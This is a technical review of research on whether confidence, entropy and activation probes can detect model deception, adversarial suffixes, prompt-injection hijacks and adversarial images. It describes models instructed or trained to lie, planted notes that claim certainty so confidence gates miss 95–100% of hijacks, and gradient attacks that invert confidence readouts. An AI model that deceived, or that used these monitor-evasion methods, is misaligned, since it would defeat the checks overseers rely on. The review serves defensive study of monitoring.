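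Qi and Lerman asked models for their views on 12 health claims and then presented counter-evidence. In Qwen3.5-9B, this overconfidence had a correlation of 0.18 with how far the model changed its view. In Llama-3.3-70B, that correlation was only 0.04, while the change in entropy had a correlation of 0.19. Even the highest of these correlations accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and the signal with the highest correlation differed between the two models.

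A related method, P(True), shows the model a finished answer and asks whether it is correct. The monitor ignores what the model writes and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies, p_T for "True" and p_F for "False":

P(True) = p_T / (p_T + p_F)

Finally, an uncertainty signal can itself be a probe that a developer trains to estimate confidence. P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, uses hidden activations to predict whether a statement is true. Both use the model's internal state, as a harm probe does, but they are trained on labels for correctness.

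### Do deception probes merely read uncertainty?

Lying might take a model more work than telling the truth. If that extra work spread the model's probabilities more widely, a probe trained on honest and deceptive answers could succeed just by detecting the spread, and an entropy gate used alongside it would mostly flag the same answers.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this idea on Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The study compared four hypotheses about what deception probes detect:

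- a single direction in activation space, shared by different kinds of deception
- a subspace, meaning a region spanned by several directions
- a convex cone, which contains only the combinations of several directions with positive weights
- entropy, with deception itself playing no separate part

According to a 2026 summary on the website Paper Notes, Kumar obtained deceptive answers by instructing the models to answer factual questions falsely, by giving them roles that involved deceiving someone, and by using MASK, a benchmark for cases where a model's answer contradicts its apparent belief. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the response. On factual questions in a neutral style, they reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all four models.

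To test the entropy hypothesis, Kumar used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to get token probabilities partway through the computation. If probes measured entropy, their scores should have correlated with it at around 0.8. The largest correlation was 0.454, so entropy explained at most about a fifth of the variation in the scores. When Kumar removed the part of the signal that entropy could account for, AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

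These two results are compatible. Deceptive answers may tend to have somewhat different entropy from honest ones, which would produce a moderate correlation, while the probe can still distinguish honest from deceptive answers that have the same entropy. The small drop is limited evidence, though, because a probe whose score starts near 1 may have several redundant clues and lose little accuracy when one is removed. Kumar's result shows that these probes don't need entropy, but it doesn't show that entropy contains no information about deception.

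The single-direction hypothesis also failed, although one piece of the evidence against it is weaker than it looks. Kumar used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Probes limited to the top component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five components exceeded 0.90 in every model. But an ordinary linear probe also scores along one direction, w, and it was nearly perfect, so the low scores show only that the direction of greatest variation is a poor choice for a probe.

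The failure to transfer is more convincing. Probes trained on one kind of deception did badly on others. In the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, switching to the layer that suited the new data did not close the gap, and neither did retraining the probes at that layer. Kumar also found no statistically significant subspace within any one kind of deception. The useful information seems to consist of many weak features that only work in combination.

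### What the probes read instead

Changes of style hurt the probes' performance far more than removing entropy did. Kumar tested the probes on eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. Mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one, which is no better than guessing. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, AUROC rose to 0.979 and 0.983. The activations had therefore contained a usable signal, but the original training data had been too narrow for the probes to learn it.

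This is encouraging for ordinary variation in how people write, but it is only weak evidence about an attacker, who can use styles a developer wouldn't think to include.

Between 29% and 41% of the factual examples labelled deceptive may also have been mislabelled, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. AUROC was unaffected, which suggests that the probes detected the instruction to lie at least as much as the lie itself.

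von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a neighbouring explanation, that probes read how likely a response is. Models usually find true statements more likely than false ones, so a probe could learn likelihood in place of truth. The researchers reversed this relationship. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with examples of such answers, until the false answer became the more likely one. A probe that follows truth should still have an AUROC near 1 on this test, while one that follows likelihood should drop below 0.5.

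Earlier probes' scores varied widely. The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest fell to 0.399, and their role-play probe scored 0.720. Anthropic's probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 0.791. Two others scored 1.000, including one trained on simple true and false statements in a chat format. Since all were linear probes, the training data probably explains most of the difference.

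This is consistent with Kumar, because likelihood and entropy are different quantities. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. If a researcher then inserts one of the unlikely answers, as von Klinski and colleagues did, the inserted text has a low likelihood even though the model was hardly uncertain. A probe could respond to that improbable text without tracking entropy.

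Compliance with instructions misled more probes than likelihood did. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers worse than chance, and the exception had inverted scores on other tests as well. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions where following the instruction meant giving a false answer. It scored 1.000 on the tests for likelihood and compliance. They designed the training data to separate truth from these two factors, so the perfect scores don't rule out other shortcuts.

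### Wrong answers and corrupted context

If probes don't simply read uncertainty, they and uncertainty signals should do well on different tasks. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared how well the two detect hallucinations, defined as wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. Their confidence signal combined the token probabilities and adjusted for the answer's length. It beat the activation probe in five of the seven models tested, the ones with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's text reports six models and a largest gap of 0.157, but its results table supports only five and a gap of 0.101.

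The researchers reported the probe's best result across several token positions, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. But its small training set was a serious disadvantage. With 500 questions and five-fold cross-validation, each probe trained on about 400 examples, and Wu and Wei's results suggest that probes on small models can need thousands. The study is good evidence that confidence is a strong baseline for detecting wrong answers and takes little compute, but not that a well-trained probe would perform worse.

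Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is that it can give a warning before the model produces any text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC at that point was 0.630, slightly higher than its 0.601 four tokens later. But the probabilities for the first token are also available by then, so a defender should compare the early probe with those before adopting it.

Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found that a probe far outperformed signals from the output probabilities. They took 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding where the problem required multiplication. They then tested how well each method could tell corrupted conversations from clean ones. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.98 in all five model variants, while the best signal from the output probabilities scored between 0.574 and 0.694.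 When the researchers left one type of error out of the training data and tested on it, the probe still scored above 0.91, so it hadn't just memorised the error types it was trained on.

Stated confidence was nearly useless for predicting errors on this task. When asked for a score, the models almost always gave one of two values, and answers with the high score were wrong about as often as answers with the low one. This is probably because a wrong number doesn't make the next step any harder. If an earlier line says that 3 × 3 is 6 and the next step is to add 4, the model can write 10 with high confidence. Its confidence measures how sure it is of the next step given the earlier lines, even when those lines contain the error that the probe is trained to detect.

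The probe had its own blind spot. Among the corrupted problems, it could not predict whether the error would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. On Llama-3.1-8B, the margin did somewhat better:

| What the monitor has to detect | Model | Activation probe (AUROC) | Output probabilities (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answer | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |
| Wrong trivia answer | Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
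| Planted error in the context | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 |
| Planted error that spoils the final answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.621 (margin) |

Goel and colleagues used the same probe for both tasks and hadn't trained it to predict failure, so a probe trained on failure labels might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a probe that detects something is wrong also detects that the answer will be wrong.

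### Confidence when a model deceives

A speaker can defend a claim firmly without believing it, so deception makes stated confidence harder to interpret. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models two questions about each of their answers: how likely the answer was to be true, and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. They call the first belief and the second commitment.

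The main experiments used the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. A fourth model read each answer and the reasoning behind it and labeled the answer as deceptive or not, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. The researchers told the models to give false answers in some tests, while in others the scenario created pressure to mislead without anyone asking for a falsehood.

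In one benchmark's scenarios with pressure alone, Qwen's deceptive answers averaged 0.35 for belief and 0.56 for commitment, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for its other answers. The difference was much larger for belief than for commitment. Telling Qwen to sound as certain as possible widened the gap between its commitment and its belief. On a set of ethical dilemmas where the researchers had asked for falsehoods, its commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 while its belief stayed below 0.08.

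Low belief was a better signal of deception than low commitment. For Qwen, low belief detected unrequested deception with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.732 and 0.723 for low commitment. For GLM, low belief reached 0.716 and 0.825. Asad and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.99 when they include requested deception, but in that case the signal may partly reflect which instructions the model had received.

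A model might report low belief in an answer only because its instructions told it to lie. To check this, the researchers showed the models their own answers again in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions. On the scenarios with pressure alone, Qwen and GLM reported an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 in deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 in other answers, so most of the difference remained.

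The signals from token probabilities were less dependable. On the benchmark where Qwen's belief fell from 0.81 to 0.35, the average probability of its tokens fell only from 0.58 to 0.56. P(True) worked fairly well for Qwen, but for GLM on the same benchmark it barely separated deceptive answers, which averaged 0.89, from the others, which averaged 0.93. A model can evidently write a false sentence with a high probability for each word and still rate the sentence as probably false when asked.

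Training can remove even that signal. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers about an 85% probability of being true. For one of them, belief, commitment and token probability each separated false answers from correct ones only about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

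### When a second signal adds something

Suppose a probe and an uncertainty signal each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, flagging every case that triggers either one would leave only 1% undetected. If they miss the same cases, 10% still get through, and the uncertainty signal has added only false positives. A second signal therefore has to catch cases that the probe misses, at a false positive rate the operator can accept, and separate AUROC figures aren't enough to tell whether it does. Roy and colleagues recommend combining probes with confidence signals, but they didn't test the combination.

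A signal that passes this test on ordinary data may still fail against an attacker. For example, two linear monitors might read the same activation with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ at right angles, so that a shift along either vector changes only one score. An attacker can lower both scores by shifting the activation against w₁ and w₂ at once. If evading each monitor alone takes a shift of size a, evading both takes a shift of only √2·a.

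In the earlier worked example, a shift of 0.86 in the most effective direction took a request below the threshold. Adding a second monitor of the same kind, with its direction at right angles to the first, would raise the shift needed to evade both to only about 1.2. The attacker would still have to produce that shift through text while keeping the harmful answer, and a signal closely tied to the answer could make that harder. But a low correlation between the two scores on ordinary inputs doesn't show that both are hard to lower together, because those inputs rarely move the activation in the one direction that lowers both.

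## Does low confidence give attacked inputs away?

An attacker who doesn't know that a defender monitors the model's uncertainty has no reason to hide it. Text optimised for another purpose, such as stopping the model from refusing, may also disturb the model's predictions, and a monitor could detect this.

### Rising entropy while the model reads a prompt

Many automated attacks append a string of text, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. Early suffixes were mostly gibberish, so defenders could detect them by their high perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Newer attacks produce fluent suffixes whose perplexity can be as low as that of ordinary prompts.

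Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for a lasting rise in entropy partway through the prompt. A language model predicts the next token at every position, even while it is only reading, so every token of the prompt has an entropy. Their detector takes the entropies over the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions, as a sample of normal values. It computes their median μ and a typical deviation σ, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ. It then rescales the entropy H_t at each token t of the user's message:

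Z_t = (H_t − μ) / σ

Finally, it keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k), starting from W_0 = 0

The constant k, which is 0 in the main experiments, lets a developer ignore small rises. The detector raises an alarm once W_t reaches a threshold h. Statisticians have used this procedure, called CUSUM, since the 1950s to detect when a process has drifted.

Suppose the rescaled entropies are 0.5, −0.8, 0.3, −0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.2, and h is 3.5. The running sum is then 0.5, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.9, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.9, so the alarm comes at the eighth token. The sum was last zero at the fourth token, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at the fifth. None of the rescaled entropies is extreme. A lone spike of 3.0 followed by negative values would not have raised an alarm.

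Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they used 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five families of attack, and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose the harmless prompts so that perplexity would not distinguish them from the attacks, and its AUROC was only 0.46 to 0.51. The entropy detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. On Llama-2-7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and in all of those attacks it raised the alarm inside the suffix.

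Most of the benefit came from adding up evidence over many tokens. On Llama-2-7B, the running sum of entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the highest entropy at any single token. Summing the improbability of each prompt token instead raised the AUROC to 0.92.

The detector raises too many false alarms to work alone. In a separate, smaller test, it caught 83% to 84% of attacks but flagged 18% to 29% of harmless prompts. It did better as a first filter for Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, the filter cut calls to the first version of Llama Guard by 42%. The share of attacks caught (recall) fell from 0.85 to 0.82, while the share of alarms that were correct (precision) rose from 0.77 to 0.81.

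Detection was worse on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 in the main test. Part of this drop occurs because each family is small, so false alarms lower F1 more. For example, a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 20% give an F1 of 0.82 with 1,012 attacks and as many harmless prompts, but 0.59 with 200 attacks and the same harmless prompts. The rest of the drop suggests that a threshold tuned on known attacks doesn't fit new ones well. Also, nobody had optimised these suffixes to keep entropy steady, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might try.

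### Harmful requests that the activations still reveal

Activations can also retain traces of a harmful request after an attack has changed the model's answer. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural-network probe at each layer of open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wrapping harmful requests in other text, such as a role-play, cut refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of the middle-layer probes by only 6%.

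Liu and colleagues call this a recognition–enforcement gap. They argue that the later layers, which do most to shape the answer's wording, override a signal still present in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the activations for original and wrapped requests stayed fairly similar through the middle of the model and diverged sharply after layer 25.

The probe could have learned to separate the training examples by subject or style rather than recognize harmful intent, because the harmful examples were 1,000 captions derived from explicit images and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. On a benchmark that mixed tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, a detector that combined several layers had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.78. Liu and colleagues describe the signals as correlates of harmful prompting, not proof that the model understands the intent.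 They also report that gradient-based attacks evaded the combined detector in up to 58% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's figure of more than 94% accuracy under attack.

If a model's middle layers detect a problem but its last layers still produce a compliant answer, the conflict might lower the model's confidence in that answer. That would help defenders, because many commercial services return output probabilities but not activations.

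### Good ranking, poor blocking

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests confidence gates on a simpler task than judging harm. A program sends a news article to a model, gets a probability for each of four topics, and files the article under the most probable one. In a hijack, someone who controls part of the article plants text that changes the answer to a topic of their choice. The gate compares the top probability with a cutoff.

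The test covered three general language models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash. It also covered Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14, two models available only for choosing among given options. The researchers wrote the attack texts by hand, without using gradients.

Low confidence initially seemed to be a good warning sign. In a test with fifteen different planted texts on 200 articles, it separated hijacked answers from answers to unaltered articles with an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93 on all five models. The margin and entropy separated them about as well.

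The researchers then used 100 other unaltered articles to set the cutoff, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. Their attack was a plain note that falsely presented the wrong topic as already verified. GPT-6 Luna wasn't already giving the attacker's topic on 189 test articles, so those could be hijacked. The note succeeded on 114 of them. The gate flagged 38 of those hijacks and missed 76, or 67%, even though the AUROC for the same answers was 0.91.

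A high AUROC and a high miss rate can occur together because the model is almost certain about most unaltered articles. Suppose the top probability is above 0.9 for 92 of 100 unaltered articles and between 0.40 and 0.66 for the other 8, while ten hijacked answers each have a top probability of 0.68. Every hijacked answer has a lower top probability than 92 of the 100 unaltered articles, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a cutoff high enough to catch the hijacked answers would also flag the other 8 unaltered articles, a false positive rate of 8%. An operator who can accept only 5% has to choose a lower cutoff, which catches no hijacked answers.

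The real numbers were similar. For GPT-6 Luna, the cutoff was 0.62, and the median top probability of the hijacked answers was 0.68. Increasing the target false-positive rate from 5% to 10% raised the cutoff to 0.76, but the gate still missed 35% of the hijacks.

The result also depended heavily on the articles used to set the cutoff. In a larger run with different articles, Yao and colleagues set the cutoff using 500 articles, and the gate missed 36% of hijacks on GPT-6 Luna. When they instead set it using repeated random draws of 100 articles from those 500, the share missed ranged from 24% to 64%. An operator with only 100 examples would have little idea how well the gate worked. Across the three language models and both runs, the gate missed between 36% and 73% of the plain note's hijacks.

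### Text that claims certainty

The plain note requires no knowledge of the gate. To imitate an attacker who knows that the defender reads confidence, Yao and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the label was certain. This attacker doesn't need to know the cutoff or send the model a single query, yet nearly every hijack now passed:

| Model | Articles used to set the cutoff | Plain note: hijacks missed | With a claim of certainty: hijacks missed |
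|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 76 of 114 (67%) | 186 of 187 (99%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 500 | 89 of 250 (36%) | 365 of 383 (95%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 100 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 192 of 192 (100%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 500 | 65 of 121 (54%) | 386 of 386 (100%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100 | 32 of 44 (73%) | 191 of 193 (99%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 500 | 62 of 116 (53%) | 382 of 385 (99%) |

The claim made hijacks much more common and made the model more confident in them. On GPT-6 Luna, the median top probability of hijacked answers rose from 0.68 to 0.96. Among articles that both notes hijacked, the share that the gate missed was 27 to 46 percentage points higher with the claim, so the extra misses didn't come only from newly hijacked articles.

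Gates that used the margin or entropy did no better, missing 93% to 100% of these hijacks. For news, low confidence still ranked the hijacks somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.78. When the researchers repeated the test by having the models label film reviews positive or negative, the gate missed 98% to 100% of hijacks, and the AUROC was 0.51 on two of the three language models.

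A model's probabilities depend on everything in its context, including the planted text. If a note counts as evidence about the topic, a more emphatic note will tend to shift the probabilities further. As with the planted errors in Goel and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the model's confidence doesn't indicate whether the context is reliable.

Yao and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram that is closer to safety monitoring, because its models served as guardrails for AI agents. After an attack reversed a decision, confidence in the new decision was as high as it had been in the old one. Sending up to 10% of all traffic to review, chosen from the low-margin decisions, reduced the share of attacks that got through only from 60% to 54%.

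Defenders also can't reliably use a model's confidence to predict which inputs are vulnerable. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tests how well a model's confidence on an item before an attack predicts whether planted text will hijack that item. The median AUROC was 0.73 for the released version of the model Laya and 0.51 for a fine-tuned version. Planted text hijacked 48% of the items in the quarter on which the released version had been most confident.

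### Which defences held

Checking the answer with a second model helped only if that model wasn't susceptible to the same text. When the note with the claim of certainty misled one of the three language models, each of the others gave the same wrong topic in 99% to 100% of cases. Asking the same model again, with the question reworded and the options shuffled, produced the same wrong topic every time.

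Jev 1.14 agreed with the hijacked answers in only 10% to 12% of cases. When a gate also flagged every disagreement with Jev, 11% of the hijacks got past it on Kimi-K3 and 12% on Qwen3.8-Flash. The combined gate couldn't meet a 5% false positive rate with GPT-6 Luna, because Jev and GPT-6 Luna disagreed on 6% of the unaltered articles used to set the cutoff.

That success may not hold if an attacker also targets Jev. Yao and colleagues gave a program query access to each model and had it try combinations of handwritten phrases. The text it found for Jev hijacked 78% of articles, compared with 11% to 16% for the note claiming certainty. The text it found for Microsoft-Decision-1 hijacked 95%.

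Changing the prompt worked better than reading the probabilities. The researchers placed the article between markers and added explicit rules stating that everything between them was data and that the model should ignore any instructions there. They compared this with a two-sentence warning that the article was untrusted. The table gives the share of articles that the note claiming certainty still hijacked:

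| Protection in the prompt | GPT-6 Luna | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brief warning | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Markers, with rules after the question | 33% | not tested | not tested |
| Markers, with rules in the system message | 3% | 2% | 2% |

On GPT-6 Luna, a planted text that imitated the markers hijacked 89% of articles when the rules came after the question, but only 4% when the same rules were in the system message. The researchers tried only three such texts, on 100 articles each, so a more determined attacker might do better. The brief warning did little for the language models, but on Microsoft-Decision-1 it reduced the number of articles hijacked by the note from 288 to 0, out of 384.

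### From output probabilities to internal signals

These attacks used no gradients, so even a fairly weak attacker can achieve these miss rates. Someone with white-box access could use the same texts and improve on them. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on low confidence alone in gates based on output probabilities.

The results from Yao and colleagues are much weaker evidence about activations, which the study didn't examine. The log ratio of the two top probabilities depends on one direction in the final activation, while a probe usually reads a different direction in an earlier layer. Text that raises confidence in the answer therefore needn't lower the probe's score, and the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the two can diverge. A harm probe would also have little to detect in a mislabelled sports article. A probe for planted instructions would be more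 relevant, but the study didn't test one.

The running sum of entropies is also untested against text planted in other documents. Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed it for suffixes in a user's own message and leave planted text to future work. A short, fluent note may not disturb the model's predictions for long enough to raise an alarm. Reading confidence from a model's internals does not guarantee safety either, since Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that gradient attacks on images could invert such readouts in some models.

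### Asking the model how confident it is

A defender who can't see probabilities or activations can still ask the model for a confidence score. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested these scores, mostly on the older models Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5.

The first test used altered film reviews from a public benchmark, designed to cause wrong answers without regard to confidence. The reviews reduced accuracy, but average stated confidence fell by no more than 5%. A gate based on this score would hardly have detected the attack, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

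Obadinma and Zhu then attacked the confidence score itself by swapping words for synonyms, introducing typing errors and making other small edits. This lowered the score for under 5% to 85% of questions, depending on the model and how they asked for confidence. When the score fell, it fell by about 20 points on average. Scores were easiest to move when the model had to rate each step of its reasoning. In one such test, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell from 86% to 67%.

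These attacks lowered confidence, which would trigger a gate rather than evade it. They might help someone who wanted to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, but they don't show that an attacker can make a model sound surer of a wrong answer. Stated confidence is sensitive to small edits, but it can also stay steady when the answer changes. In one test on Llama-3-8B, adding random words to the system prompt changed more than 70% of the answers but lowered average confidence by only 1.3 points. Obadinma and Zhu report that common defences were largely ineffective or made matters worse.

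*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) helps explain this pattern. It reports that the components that produce these confidence scores respond to the model's chosen answer and are largely insensitive to whether it is correct. An attack that changes the answer therefore needn't lower the score.

The stated confidence score reflects more than the output probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a linear readout of the activation just after the answer explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence. A readout just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, explained only about 20%, and interventions there had no effect on the score. Stated confidence could therefore react differently from output probabilities to the planted notes that Yao and colleagues used, but their experiments don't show how it would react.

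Smaller models' stated confidence may contain little signal to attack. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The entropy of their output distinguished right from wrong answers substantially better than their stated confidence did.

Stated confidence can also rise without an attacker. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a model rated the same partial reasoning higher, on average, when unrelated context was added. A gate with a cutoff set on short, clean prompts could therefore miss more errors in long conversations.

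A change in a model's stated confidence over a conversation may be more informative than its level. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) examines models under repeated attempts to talk them out of correct answers. When a model eventually gave in, its stated confidence had declined step by step beforehand, and lower confidence at the start was a sign of vulnerability. But asking models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

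## Do confidence signals survive an attacker who uses gradients against them?

The planted notes in the previous section raised a model's confidence with ordinary sentences. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which small changes to the input would shift the confidence signal most. Researchers have tested this mainly on images, first with image classifiers and more recently with models that answer questions about pictures.

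### Uncertainty as a detector of altered images

It was reasonable to hope that uncertainty would expose attacks. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) describes a hypothesis that adversarial images lie away from natural images, in regions where training has done little to constrain the network's predictions. A good measure of uncertainty should be high there.

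Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. They ran the network many times on the same picture and looked at how much its answers varied. If F_r is the list of class probabilities in run r, the uncertainty is

U = average of ‖F_r‖² − ‖average of F_r‖²

which equals the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If one run gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.5, 0.5), U is 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. On handwritten digits, adversarial images had a clearly different distribution of uncertainty from both ordinary images and images with the same amount of random noise.

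Carlini and Wagner (2017), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector along with nine others. It caught 96% of the digits altered by two older attacks, with a false positive rate below 1%. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, the detector caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered photographs from CIFAR-10.

They then attacked the network and the detector together. In their first attempt, the detector still caught 60% of the images, because a poorly chosen objective gave the search unhelpful gradients. With a better objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have thought the detector much more robust than it was.

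Dropout made the attack harder, because an altered image had to fool the network whichever units were switched off. The average change to an image of a digit grew from 2.05 to 3.68 in Euclidean distance, close to what people can notice. The average change to a photograph grew fivefold but stayed invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken".

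*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* reports that dropout also fails to assign high uncertainty to some unfamiliar inputs. Some measures treated harmless but unusual images, such as blends of two pictures, the same way as adversarial ones. So even without an adaptive attacker, these measures partly detected unfamiliarity rather than attacks.

### Changing the confidence but not the prediction

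In those experiments, the attacker wanted a wrong label and had to hide the uncertainty that came with it. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that corrupts only the confidence and leaves every prediction unchanged. It lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. Because no prediction has to change, very small alterations to the input are enough.

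EfficientNetB0, one of the networks tested, classified 77.67% of ImageNet photographs correctly both before and after the attack. The damage was measured by the error rate among predictions above a confidence cutoff, averaged over all possible cutoffs. This average rose from 6.9% to 55.3% when the attack could change each colour value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The average would have been 55.8% if every wrong prediction had ranked above every correct one, so the attack came close to producing the worst possible ranking.

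The attack also worked on dropout, on ensembles (groups of networks that average their predictions) and on SelectiveNet, a network trained to decline uncertain cases. In one version of SelectiveNet, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. The attack did less damage to larger ensembles than to smaller ones, but it damaged all of them badly. Galil and El-Yaniv also succeeded without access to the target network's weights, by computing the changes on other networks. With changes of up to 0.05, the average error became 3.5 to 6.5 times as high. But the attacker had to know, or guess well, which predictions were correct.

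### Seven readouts in four vision-language models

Khanmohammadi and colleagues extended this test to models that write their answers. They used four open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model answered questions from GQA, VQAv2 and the yes-or-no benchmark POPE. For each model and benchmark, they selected 500 questions the model had answered correctly and 500 it had answered wrongly.

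They tested seven readouts, or ways to get a confidence score from the model. One was the probability of the answer's tokens. Two were the probes P(IK) and SAPLMA, which in this test were small neural networks that read the final layer. Two more measured how stable the model's internal state was when disturbed. Another combined the other readouts. The last, which the paper calls the coupled readout, was a probe limited to the directions in activation space that matter most for choosing the answer. They left out methods that ask the model the same question many times and compare the answers.

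The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8/255. These changes were small but not always invisible. The answer had to stay byte-for-byte identical, which left 11,959 of the 12,000 questions.

For each question, the researchers looked for the lowest and highest scores a readout could give without the answer changing. Suppose a correct answer normally scores 0.8 but can be moved anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and a wrong answer normally scores 0.4 but can be moved anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. An attacker who knows which answer is correct can lower its score to 0.3 and raise the wrong answer's score to 0.7, so that the wrong answer ranks higher.

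On unaltered images, the median AUROC across the seven readouts was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. Under attack, it was at most 0.09. The researchers tested each readout on four models and three benchmarks, and AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations. When the search found no harmful change for a question, they kept that question's original score, which made the measured damage smaller.

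A real attacker usually won't know which answers are correct, so the researchers also tested one who pushed high scores down and low scores up. They did this only for P(IK) and SAPLMA, the two readouts for which they had separate data to decide what counted as a high score. AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. This attack can do less damage because it can only reverse the existing ranking. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.81 gives 0.19, so a more informative readout becomes more misleading when reversed.

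### What happens to a gate

The researchers also simulated a confidence gate that used the combined readout and accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. They kept its threshold fixed under attack. The table shows the share of accepted answers that were correct, adjusted to how often each model is normally right:

| Model and benchmark | No gate | Gate, no attack | Gate, attack on token probability | Gate, attack on the gate itself |
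|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, POPE | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| LLaVA, GQA | 85.9% | 97.3% | 82.0% | 62.1% |
| Molmo, POPE | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, GQA | 75.2% | 93.8% | 90.1% | 56.5% |

When the attack targeted the gate itself, using the gate was worse than accepting every answer in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark. When the attack targeted token probability, the gate was still worse in 8 of the 12. These figures include correct answers that the attack caused the gate to reject, which isn't necessary for an attacker who only wants wrong answers accepted. The more relevant figure for evasion is that the attack on token probability moved 84.8% of the wrong answers from rejected to accepted for InternVL on POPE.

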